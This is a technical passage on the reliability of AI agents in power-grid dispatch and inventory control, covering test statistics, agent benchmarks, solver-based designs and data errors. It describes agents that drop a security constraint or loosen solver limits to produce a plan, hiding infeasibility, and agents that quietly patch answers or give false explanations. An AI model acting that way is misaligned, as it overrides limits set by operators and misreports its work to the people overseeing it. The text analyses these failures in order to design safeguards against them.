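### What a clean record can prove

Once there is a target, someone has to show that the agent meets it. The best possible test result is a long run without any harmful decision. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a run, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

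$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

Showing that the rate of harmful decisions is below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 decisions with no harmful ones. A dispatch agent makes that many in 104 days. The trial can run in shadow mode, where the agent works on live data but nobody carries out its decisions. If one harmful decision occurs during the trial, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the trial takes 165 days. Showing a rate below one in a million takes three million decisions with no harmful ones, or 28.5 years.

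One in a million is also the combined error rate of the example agent and its independent check. At that rate, they would make one harmful decision in 9.5 years, and confirming this by watching them work together would take 28.5 years. A company could instead test them separately, by running the agent for 104 days and giving the check 300 deliberately bad decisions. If the check caught them all, its miss rate would be below about 1%. This is much quicker, but the engineers who invent the bad decisions may not think of the ones that both the agent and the check would get wrong, and these shared errors have the largest effect on the result.

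Real trials provide weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests, because consecutive decisions are made under similar conditions. Demand at 10:05, for example, is nearly the same as at 10:00. If the agent's decisions within each hour tend to be right or wrong together, 30,000 decisions amount to only 2,500 independent cases, and the bound rises to about one in 830. If whole days go right or wrong together, 104 days without an error only show that the error rate is below about 3%. A trial from June to September also contains no winter storm, however many decisions it includes. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that a result from one environment does not carry over to another.

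Updates weaken the evidence further, because a new model, a reworded instruction or a changed tool may fix one error and introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the possible damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time again. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the 104 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so a company that always used the latest model would barely finish one trial before it had to start the next. It could keep the old version longer if the supplier allowed it, but is unlikely to be able to keep it for 28.5 years.

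Littlewood and Strigini wrote about conventional software, at a time when aviation rules asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They did not consider that demand absurd. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Their point was that no feasible test could show that software met it. For someone with no prior opinion of a program, they calculated the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after a failure-free period *t*₀:

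$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 104 days without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 104 days without one, and about a 22% chance of running a full year. Stronger claims require strong prior reasons to trust the design. Engineers may have such reasons for something as simple as a protection relay, but Littlewood and Strigini found them mostly lacking for complex software. They are weaker still for a language model, because nobody can derive its behaviour from its design.

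Debugging doesn't solve the problem either, because it tends to remove the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. For one command and control system, improving the mean time to failure 3.7-fold took nearly twelve times as much testing in total. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

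Simulation is a good way to find an agent's failures but a weak way to prove that they are rare. A simulated agent doesn't have to wait five minutes between decisions. At 30 seconds per decision, as in the car-charging test by Rojas and colleagues, 100 copies of an agent could work through three million cases in about ten days, so computing time is no longer the obstacle it was in 1993. But the rule of three then gives an upper limit for the failure rate in the simulator, which contains only the storms, faulty meters and misleading emails that someone thought to include.

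Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need ultra-reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety case could never assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability lower than one in 10,000 per demand. Separate protection had to provide any further reliability. The same ceiling would suit a dispatch agent, because one in 10,000 is roughly what a trial of a few months can support. Any reliability beyond that should come from hard limits that software or equipment enforces and the agent cannot change, because engineers can test a simple limit far more thoroughly than an agent.

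### What researchers have measured

In published measurements, agents fall far short of one error in 10,000. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, and estimates the length, or horizon, at which an agent's success rate drops to 50% or to 80%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none involves running a grid or a warehouse. The newest entry, from May 2026, is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

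The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over one hour at 80%. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth, which is small next to that gap. Extrapolating a curve through the February values to 99% would give tasks of about nine seconds. METR publishes no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure it. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to those at lower rates, so they may improve quickly from a low starting point. But even if an agent succeeded in all of the roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation, the rule of three would only put its failure rate below about 0.3%.

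A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks, and an agent's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Consistent failures are easier to manage because a company can identify the tasks they affect and keep those for people.

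Rabanser and colleagues measure this directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, five times on each task. One set of tasks, GAIA, contains 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, and the team used only the 26 tasks whose answer keys had passed a check. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share *p̂* of its runs, outcome consistency is

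$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

This measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. Averaged over all tasks, it distinguishes an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks from one that solves each task 60% of the time.

Consistency was low for all the models, even though the team had switched off deliberate randomness where possible. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to approach a task. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool errors and changed data formats well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when someone reworded the request. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common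 violation.

These results come from two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and another language model judged the violations. A dispatch agent that calls a solver may well be more consistent than one that searches the web, because it has far less room to vary, but this study can't establish its error rate. Five successes in five runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% on that task.

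The findings on confidence matter most to anyone who expects an agent to ask for help when it needs it. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent after each task how sure it was of its result. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. On GAIA, most models were modestly able to tell their good answers from their bad ones. On τ-bench, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could do so. For most of the others, sending the least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than choosing cases at random.

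## Dividing the work between the language model and the solver

An agent that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should at least avoid work that other software does better, most clearly arithmetic. In the most common design, the language model reads the request, selects the tools, fills in the problem and explains the result, while a solver computes the numbers. Rojas and colleagues let an agent report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and the result passed an explicit check. The check covers physical limits and whether the numbers in the agent's text match the tool's output. If the check fails, the agent must report the failure instead of quietly patching the answer.

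### When the model does the arithmetic itself

To test the rule, Rojas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the data for four standard test networks and asked for the power flow, meaning the voltage at every node and the flow on every line. The models' training data probably included these networks, so the team randomly changed loads and generator settings to make 40 versions of each. The models worked from the text alone in one set of runs and could call a power-flow solver in the other.

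| Test network | Average error per line, model alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes | 2.3 to 5.2 MW | Under 0.003 MW |
| 30 nodes | 6.4 to 10.9 MW | Under 0.003 MW |
| 57 nodes | 31 to 41 MW | Under 0.003 MW |
| 118 nodes | 54 to 99 MW | Under 0.003 MW |

The models alone did much better on voltages, with an average error of less than 1% on the 118-node network. This is partly because the voltages in a healthy grid all lie close to the nominal value. Someone who checked only the voltages might trust the whole answer, even though the flows were physically impossible. At an average node, the power entering and the power leaving differed by 61 to 95 MW.

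Using a newer model did not solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on the largest network. The test did not let the models run code. An agent today would probably write a small power-flow program instead of guessing, but that program would itself be a solver, and nobody would have tested it.

In the car-charging test, GPT-4o's bad arithmetic looked like a saving when it worked without a solver. Its schedules cost $95 a day, compared with $101 for the solver's, because they left 209 kWh undelivered instead of 28. They also drew up to 77 kW at a site limited to 50 kW. With the solver, the agent matched the optimal schedule on all 20 test days. Rojas and colleagues rightly say that this is expected of an agent that calls the solver, but it does show that the model passed the problem in and the result out without a mistake. With five runs for each day, that is about 100 runs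 per model without an error, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3%.

Some researchers still want the language model to produce the answer. PowerGraph-LLM, for example, describes the grid to the model as a graph and uses examples in the prompt to have it solve the optimal power flow problem. In their talk *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI*, Gao, Xavier and Qiu (2026) of the US government's Argonne National Laboratory argue against using AI as the solver. They say that accuracy matters too much and that the power industry won't accept a black box for tasks such as clearing a market. This is their judgement rather than a test result, but it is consistent with the errors in the table.

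### GridMind: the solver finds the plan

Argonne also built GridMind, one of the best-known examples of the common design. It has one agent for optimal power flow and one for outage studies, plus a planner that assigns the work and a coordinator that passes results between them. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) includes a conversation that starts with a user typing "solve 118", meaning the 118-node test network.

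1. The language model identifies the network and calls the optimal power flow tool.
2. The solver finds the cheapest plan in 3.4 seconds. The whole request takes about 33.
3. The software stores the plan in a fixed format, with a named field for each quantity, so that both agents read the same numbers.
4. A validation program checks the plan, and the language model writes a summary.
5. When the user asks about critical outages, the outage agent removes each of 173 lines and 13 transformers in turn, reruns the power flow and ranks the results.

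Jin and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. All of them solved the 118-node dispatch problem every time, although the timing results come from only five runs. Small models did as well as large ones, which makes sense if the solver does the difficult computation. GridMind records how much text the models process, but the paper doesn't report the cost.

In the outage study, five models listed the same five critical elements and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini listed a slightly different set and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer, so they couldn't tell whether the five models had missed a more severe overload or GPT-5 Mini had reported one that doesn't exist. They had left the ranking of outages to the language model. A short program that sorts outages by a written formula would give the same list every time.

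The outage study in the published conversation lists the same five elements but finds no overloads, and the highest loading in its detailed checks is about 4.5% of the limit. The two results may come from different data or software versions, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Loadings that low on a grid serving 4,242 MW also suggest that the file contains placeholder limits.

The generators in the plan produce 3,868 MW, 374 MW less than the load. Jin and colleagues write that a result must pass a power-balance check before the model interprets it, yet this one went through with a quality score of 7.2 out of 10. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested causes, but the outage study then used the same unresolved case. The gap may be harmless, since the paper lists 54 generators for this network and only 53 appear in the conversation, so the total may leave out a large one. In that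 case, the solver could be right and the summary of its result wrong.

Argonne National Laboratory's feature story *GridMind* says the system "consistently produced correct results" with different models. That is fair for the dispatch problem, but the outage results don't support it. The story also presents GridMind as a co-pilot for operators, not a replacement, which is the right role for a prototype with these gaps.

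### Grid-Agent: the model picks the actions

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The system is meant to repair a grid whose voltages or line flows are outside their limits, or where some nodes have lost their connection. It starts with a list of these violations. The language model chooses how to fix them, preferring to open or close switches, then to add batteries, and only then to cut load. The software applies these actions to a copy of the network and runs a power flow. If the violations are gone and no new ones have appeared, it accepts the plan. If the plan hasn't helped, it restores the copy and the model tries again.

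The solver therefore checks the model's plan but does not search for a better one. A plan that passes is feasible in the simulation, but it may cost far more than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on a 30-node transmission network, a small European distribution network and a 69-node distribution network, with up to 29 violations at once. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repaired 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than six seconds on average, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took more than 16. The paper does not report the number of runs or the cost of using the models.

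The choice of language model hardly affected the result in GridMind's dispatch test, but here it determined whether the system worked at all. That is a good reason to let a solver make the decisions wherever one can.

The perfect scores also don't cover N-1 security, which Grid-Agent doesn't check, so a repaired grid could still fail after the next outage. Grid-Agent can add a simulated battery in a moment, although installing a real one takes months. The paper claims better performance than baseline approaches, but its results compare only language models with one another. Zhang and colleagues leave the comparison with optimal power flow solvers to future work, and they describe the system as an exploration, not as ready for use.

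GridDebugAgent, which repaired 17 of 39 cases, works in a similar loop. When the same model had only one attempt and no access to the solver, it repaired three. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the solver and how much from the extra attempts, but an agent with write access to a real grid could make extra attempts only in a simulation.

### Ready-made tools or new code

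Designers also have to decide how freely the model may formulate the problem. PowerAgent, a Harvard project whose road map Xie co-wrote, includes PowerMCP, a set of ready-made connections to grid software. PowerMCP is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to describe a program so that a language model can call it. Gao and colleagues rate such fixed tools as highly reliable, but every new function needs new programming. Their own agent instead writes code for the solver, so it can combine functions in ways nobody planned, and people can inspect the code before it runs.

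Gao and colleagues developed one of the systems in this comparison and give no measurements, but the trade-off is real. A ready-made dispatch tool can have the N-1 limits built in, so the agent can't omit them, whereas new code contains only the limits the model includes when writing it.

### The same division in supply chains

Microsoft took the code-writing route in 2023 with OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply-chain plans. Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, explain it with a company that buys coffee from three suppliers, roasts it at two sites and sells it in three shops. A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2. The language model receives the question with some solved examples and writes a line of code that adds one constraint to the existing problem:

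$$x_{\text{supplier 1, roastery 2}} = 0.$$

A safeguard checks the code, the solver computes a new plan, and the language model explains how it differs from the old one.

On five planning problems, GPT-4 passed 93% of question types when the prompt contained examples of the same type, at most 84% when the examples were all of other types, and 59% without any examples. A type counted as passed only if the model got every question of that type right. Li and colleagues also saw code that ran smoothly but was "totally wrong", and requests that the model could easily misunderstand. A request to deliver something "fifteen days earlier", for example, could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline.

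The survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) credits OptiGuide with over 90% accuracy in use at Microsoft's cloud business, but Li and colleagues themselves call that result preliminary and report it only for familiar types of question. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), Microsoft still uses optimisation software to decide which supplier provides a server, when it arrives and where it goes, and the language model to answer planners' what-if questions.

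*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the solver should always make the final order decision. It used 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of which used real sales data from the clothing chain H&M. The paper's formula sets a target stock level from past demand, subtracts what is already in stock or on its way, and orders the rest up to a cap. The language model was Gemini 3 Flash. A score of 1 would mean selling everything customers wanted without ever holding leftover stock, which is usually impossible.

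| Who decides | All cases | Fixed lead times | Orders may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.59 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.61 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.63 | 0.218 |

Across all cases, the best arrangement let the model override the formula. But in a third of the cases, every order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The formula can't detect lost orders, so it kept counting goods that weren't coming, while the model often inferred that they were lost. The middle column averages the published figures for the remaining cases. In those cases, the formula alone beats the model alone, and the best arrangement is for the model to forecast demand and the formula to calculate the order.

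With steady demand, the formula scored 0.80 and the model 0.65, partly because the model treated random noise as trends. With rising demand, the formula scored 0.63 alone and 0.79 when the model supplied the forecast. The model was also poor at weighing costs. When the cost of a lost sale rose from the cost of holding a unit for one period to 19 times that amount, the share of periods that ended with stock left over rose by 13 percentage points with the formula but changed by only three with the model alone.

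The formula was simple, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge, and standard statistics could have helped it detect changes in demand, which would have removed some of the model's advantage. People also improved the results in a classroom experiment with 69 participants and three ordering problems. Those who saw the model's proposed order and its reasons before deciding scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 when the model decided with only the formula's help.

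These results support using the formula to calculate a shop's orders while its assumptions hold, and using the model to supply the forecast and watch for signs that those assumptions have failed. A missing delivery, for example, is a reason to stop using the formula and investigate.

### An optimal plan that overloads a line

The solver guarantees only that its plan is the best answer to the problem it received. Suppose a town needs 300 MW. A remote plant can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour over two equal parallel lines, each with a limit of 200 MW, and a local plant charges $50. An operator asks an agent for the cheapest dispatch within the line limits. With *r* for the remote plant's output and *l* for the local plant's, the agent writes

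$$\min\ 20r + 50l \quad \text{subject to} \quad r + l = 300, \qquad \frac{r}{2} \le 200, \qquad r, l \ge 0.$$

The solver returns *r* = 300 and *l* = 0, at a cost of $6,000 an hour, and reports that the plan is optimal. Each line carries 150 MW, or 75% of its limit. Production equals demand, and every number in the agent's summary matches the solver's output.

But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 300 MW, which is 150% of its limit. The agent left out the N-1 constraint, which for this grid is

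$$r \le 200.$$

With it, the remote plant supplies 200 MW and the local plant 100 MW, at a cost of $4,000 + $5,000 = $9,000 an hour. The faulty plan appears to cost a third less.

The mistake shows up when a separate program takes the list of lines from the operator's own records, removes each line in turn and recalculates the flows. Here that takes two short calculations. The program checks the formulation independently, but it doesn't check the records themselves. Running the solver again won't reveal the mistake, because it will solve the same incomplete problem. A second language model that reads only the summary will also miss it.

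A similar gap appears in the GridMind conversation. The dispatch plan for the 118-node network showed no voltage violations, but the outage study then found 665 across 186 outages. Some of these may come from a stricter upper voltage limit in the outage study. Still, a user who had asked only for the dispatch plan would have seen no violations.

### Six ways to get the problem wrong

Several failures, including a missing constraint, remain even when the solver is correct. The table shows each one on the two-line grid.

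| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The agent omits N-1 security | An unusually low cost, and a 150% loading when a separate program removes a line |
| Wrong units | The agent enters 0.3 because a document gives the load in gigawatts | A cost of $6 an hour |
| Stale case file | The file shows both lines in service, but one is out for repair | The plan puts 100 MW on each line, while the meters read 200 and 0 |
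| Invented data field | Asked to apply a winter limit of 150 MW, the agent writes it to a field that the solver doesn't have | An error message if the software is strict. Otherwise the plan stays the same when it should change |
| Misread infeasibility | The local plant can supply only 50 MW, so no secure plan exists, and the agent drops N-1 to get one | The log shows a failed run and then a successful run of an easier problem |
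| False explanation of a correct result | The agent says the local plant runs because the remote one has no spare capacity | Giving the remote plant more capacity doesn't change the plan |

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. Rojas and colleagues recommend tools that state the units and format of every input, which reduces errors such as using the wrong unit or the wrong case. Small unit errors are more dangerous than large ones, which are easy to see. For example, an agent that treats energy per quarter-hour as energy per hour calculates a quarter of the true load. Software should reject unknown fields and case files older than a set limit, although a recent file can still contain wrong data.

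If no plan satisfies all the limits, the operator needs to know, because someone has to decide which limit to relax or whose power to cut. An agent trying to complete its task might relax a limit itself. GridMind lets its agent loosen the solver's tolerances or try another algorithm after a failed run. This helps when the problem is numerical, but it can hide the fact that no feasible plan exists. The operator should therefore receive the solver's original status directly, with a list of everything the agent changed afterwards.

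False explanations do harm only when someone acts on them. In the table's example, a planner might pay for more capacity at the remote plant and gain nothing, because the limit is on the lines. Changing the supposed cause and solving again tests an explanation. Testing GridDebugAgent's claim that an outage had caused the high voltages would have taken only one more power flow, with the line back in service.

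The rule that every number must come from a trusted tool catches invented and misreported numbers. It catches a constraint missing from the agent's formulation only if the check has its own list of limits. A check that takes its limits from that formulation will miss any constraint the agent forgot, which counts as a shared error in the reliability arithmetic.

### When to leave the language model out

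A language model is hard to justify when a problem has the same form every time, as with five-minute dispatch or grocery orders on ordinary days. A conventional program can pass the load, prices and limits to the solver, and once someone has added the N-1 constraint, the program includes it on every run. It is also much faster, as the car-charging test showed. If planners keep asking the same ten questions, a screen with a button for each will serve them better than a chat interface.

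The usual reply is that staff spend most of their time on work around the solver, such as interpretation and handling exceptions. Gao and colleagues describe grid planning as mostly this kind of work. Li and colleagues report that answering a single what-if question at Microsoft used to require more than three operators and an on-call engineer. Microsoft could have added buttons for more of these questions, but such tools take so much engineering to maintain that they usually cover only the most common ones.

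This is a good argument for using agents on unusual requests, but nobody has shown how much time they save. Gao and colleagues note that more than 2,060 GW of American power plants and storage are waiting to connect to the grid, and that projects take about five years to go from request to operation. That wait includes permits and construction, which an agent can't speed up by running studies. Gao and colleagues also list a fair test of an agent against an expert as future work.

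Such a test would have to count the time people spend checking. If *e* is the share of formulations that turn out to be wrong, and an engineer then has to write those by hand, the agent saves time only if

$$t_{\text{agent}} + t_{\text{check}} + e\,t_{\text{write}} < t_{\text{write}}.$$

Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to set up a study and the agent needs one. If checking takes 15 minutes and the engineer has to redo the one formulation in ten that is wrong, the average is 1 + 15 + 6 = 22 minutes. But if the engineer can only check the work by building the whole problem again, the average is 67 minutes, longer than without the agent. A single added constraint, as in OptiGuide, takes a minute to read. It is therefore better for an agent to make small changes to a tested problem than to write a new one for each request.

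## Making sure the agent's data are right

Even a tested problem leads to a harmful decision when its input numbers are wrong, although the solver and the agent make no mistakes. An agent should therefore act only if its data are accurate and recent enough for that decision. This is hard to monitor because a wrong number usually looks like a right one.

### How the picture of a grid goes wrong

Suppose a town receives 200 MW over two equal lines. One line has tripped, but the software still lists it as in service and expects both to carry the same flow. Meters on the lines, each with a usual error of 2 MW, read 200 and 0. The best fit the state estimator can find is 100 MW per line, which leaves a sum of squared errors of

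$$\frac{(200-100)^2}{2^2} + \frac{(0-100)^2}{2^2} = 5{,}000.$$

With a correct list of lines, the sum would be around 1. At a sum of 5,000, the software rejects the solution, which is inconvenient but warns the operator.

With both meters gone, the only remaining meter measures the town's total supply. It reads 200 MW, which exactly matches the model's prediction of 100 + 100. The model is as wrong as before, but no mismatch reveals the error. When telemetry is missing, operators lose both the measurement itself and a way to catch other errors.

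Line ratings can be wrong too. A line heats up and sags as it carries more power, and wind cools it, so its rating depends on an assumed wind speed. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed first in the blackout of August 2003, assumed 1.9 metres per second for many of its summer emergency ratings. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the wind in parts of the Akron area was no stronger than 0.6 metres per second that afternoon.

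Local grids deliver power over three wires, called phases, and many houses connect to only one of them. If the records put a rooftop solar system on the wrong phase, the software predicts a voltage rise on one wire when it occurs on another. Xia (2026) notes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that such records are often wrong, and that researchers are working on ways to infer the phase from smart-meter data.

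### What operators did not know on 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. That afternoon, two control rooms lost track of the grid's condition for unrelated reasons.

The Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability in the region, lost its state estimate at 12:15. The estimator still treated a line as in service after it had gone out, so its solution no longer fitted the readings. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the fault he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he went to lunch without switching it back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped, and the estimator was not receiving that line's status either.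 An engineer suspected that line at 15:09, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. Another 20 minutes passed before the operator phoned the neighbouring coordinator, PJM, to check. MISO had a valid solution again at 15:41 and normal automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It mattered only because the estimator could not solve without its correct status.

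FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting valid measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to point out the ones that mattered. The system had no alarm for its own failure, so the operators couldn't distinguish a stalled alarm system from one with nothing to report. At 14:41 the server that ran the software failed. A backup took over all its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid value as a flat line, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether they did.

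Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and tripped while loaded to 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarm for any of them. At 15:36 MISO phoned to warn them about an overload that would follow if the Hanna–Juniper line failed, but the line had failed four minutes earlier.

Operators with an accurate picture of the grid would have had about 40 minutes to act after it lost N-1 security at 15:05. By 15:46, only cutting at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The task force also blames untrimmed trees, which better data would not have fixed, and FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage problems.

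An agent in that control room could easily have made the same mistake. If it had relied on the alarm list, it would have found no new entries and carried on. But the operators also received many clues by phone from power plants, neighbouring utilities and MISO, and language models are fairly good at combining scattered messages. An agent that compared those calls with the breaker readings might have noticed that the alarms had failed well before 15:42, when an operator first told the IT staff.

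### Stock records that differ from the shelf

Wrong stock records are normal in shops. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, found errors in 64.7% of about 140,000 records from 11 British grocery stores. The record was too high in 39.4% and too low in 25.3%. Theft, spoilage, misplaced goods and mistakes in recording transactions contribute. The median error was three or four units, roughly a third of the item's stock.

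In these figures, a record counts as wrong even if it is off by a single unit, though five missing cans of beans hardly matter to a store that sells hundreds. For *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies*, Glock, Syntetos and Rekik (2025) interviewed 25 retail executives and found little agreement on how large an error must be to count.

An error in the data matters if it changes when or how much the agent orders. If the shop that reorders at 410 units has a record that is 50 units too high, the agent orders when only 360 are left. That just covers average sales until the delivery, so the chance of running out before then rises from 5% to 50%. A record that is 50 units too low only makes the agent order early. The direction of the error therefore matters, but Glock and colleagues found that only 9 of the 47 uses of an error measure in the research literature show it.

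The worst case is an empty shelf that the records show as stocked. Nobody can buy the item, so the recorded stock never falls and the software never reorders. An agent that forecasts from sales may even conclude that demand has fallen. Rekik and colleagues compared a store that had just counted its entire stock with a similar store that hadn't. The count raised sales by about 11% over the next two months, and the whole gain came from items whose records had overstated the stock. With only one store in each group, a local event could explain part of the gain, but it would be less likely to raise sales of only those items.

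Outdated lead times do similar damage. If deliveries now take 12 days instead of nine, the same shop should reorder when stock falls to 537 units. If the agent still waits until stock falls to 410, the shop will run out before about 98% of deliveries arrive.

Duplicate orders often start with a missing confirmation. An agent sends an order, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the agent sends the order again. If both messages carry the same order number, the supplier's software can discard the repeat. But if the agent gives up on a late delivery and places a new order, that order has a new number and the software can't identify it as a duplicate. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, the model did well by inferring that missing orders were lost, but in that test they were. A real agent should check with the supplier before reordering, because the original order may only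 be late.

### Timestamps and a common vocabulary

The cheapest remedy is to store every value with the time of its measurement and an expiry time after which the agent may not use it. The timestamp has to come from the meter itself. FirstEnergy's charts scrolled at normal speed, so a time added by the display would have looked perfectly current next to a frozen value. How long a reading stays useful depends on how fast the quantity can change:

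$$t_{\text{expiry}} = \frac{\text{distance to the limit}}{\text{fastest plausible change}}.$$

If the flow on a power line is 20 MW below the line's limit and can rise by at most 5 MW a minute, the agent can rely on a reading for four minutes before the line might exceed its limit. If the flow is only 5 MW below the limit, the agent can rely on the reading for one minute.

This formula doesn't work for a breaker, which can open at any moment. Breakers and alarm systems need a regular test signal instead, so that the agent can tell a fault from a period with nothing to report. Outage records also need a deadline for updates. In 2003, some companies reported line outages to a shared database immediately and others only once a day, and no rule set a deadline.

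A timestamp doesn't help if two programs use different names for the same line. Before MISO's estimator could read a line's status automatically, someone had to match the names and link the data to the software. Nobody had done this for the line that caused the trouble at 12:15. PNNL's solution for agents is the Common Information Model (CIM), an open vocabulary that covers equipment, network connections and live measurements. In OATI's account of a 2026 conference panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson warned that language models invent data classes and sometimes write queries in the wrong language. With a fixed vocabulary, software can reject a request for an invented class.

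Anderson's talk *Distributed Architecture for T&D Data Integration* describes a test system for utilities in Vermont that uses CIM to map live readings from control systems and smart meters onto a single power-flow model. PNNL calls this a single source of truth. Removing conflicting copies is mostly a benefit, but a conflict between two copies is sometimes the only sign that one of them is wrong. Even when a standard ensures that everyone means the same breaker, a breaker recorded as closed may actually be open.

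### Comparing sources and refusing to act

Finding a false value takes a second source. Two meters on the same line will always differ a little, so the software needs a threshold. A common choice is to investigate when

$$|z_1 - z_2| > 3\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where *z* is each reading and σ each meter's usual error. For two meters with errors of 2 MW, the threshold is about 8.5 MW.

In a shop, sales can serve as the second source. If an item normally sells two a day and customers buy independently, the chance of three days without a sale is *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, so someone should look at the shelf. In a store with 10,000 such items, staff would still check about 25 of them in any three days because of chance alone, which seems tolerable. Rekik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which runs of zero sales triggered counts of eight products, and sales improved.

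When two sources disagree, the agent should not choose one because it lets the agent proceed. It should also hesitate to correct records on its own. An early study of a US government supply facility, also cited by Rekik and colleagues, found that correction procedures had caused about 80% of the discrepancies.

If nobody can settle the disagreement in time, or if a value has expired, the agent should not act. As with other hard limits, software outside the language model has to enforce this. Someone must also decide in advance what happens instead, since a grid needs dispatch instructions even when the agent is unavailable. The operator might keep the last plan for one more interval, take over manually or run the grid with wider safety margins. MISO's estimator in effect stopped acting when its solution failed at 12:15, but nothing replaced it, and MISO went without early warnings for most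 of the afternoon.

Refusing too readily is also a problem. If a decision requires 200 readings and each is available 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all 200 are available only 82% of the time, so the agent would refuse almost one decision in five. The list of required data should therefore include only values that could change the decision.

### When the agent and its check share a mistake

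FirstEnergy's backup server failed from a common cause, meaning that one fault disabled both a system and its safeguard. The backup was a separate machine, but it ran the same stalled program. An agent and its check have the same weakness if both rely on one state estimate. That shared reliance is one source of the shared errors considered in the reliability arithmetic.

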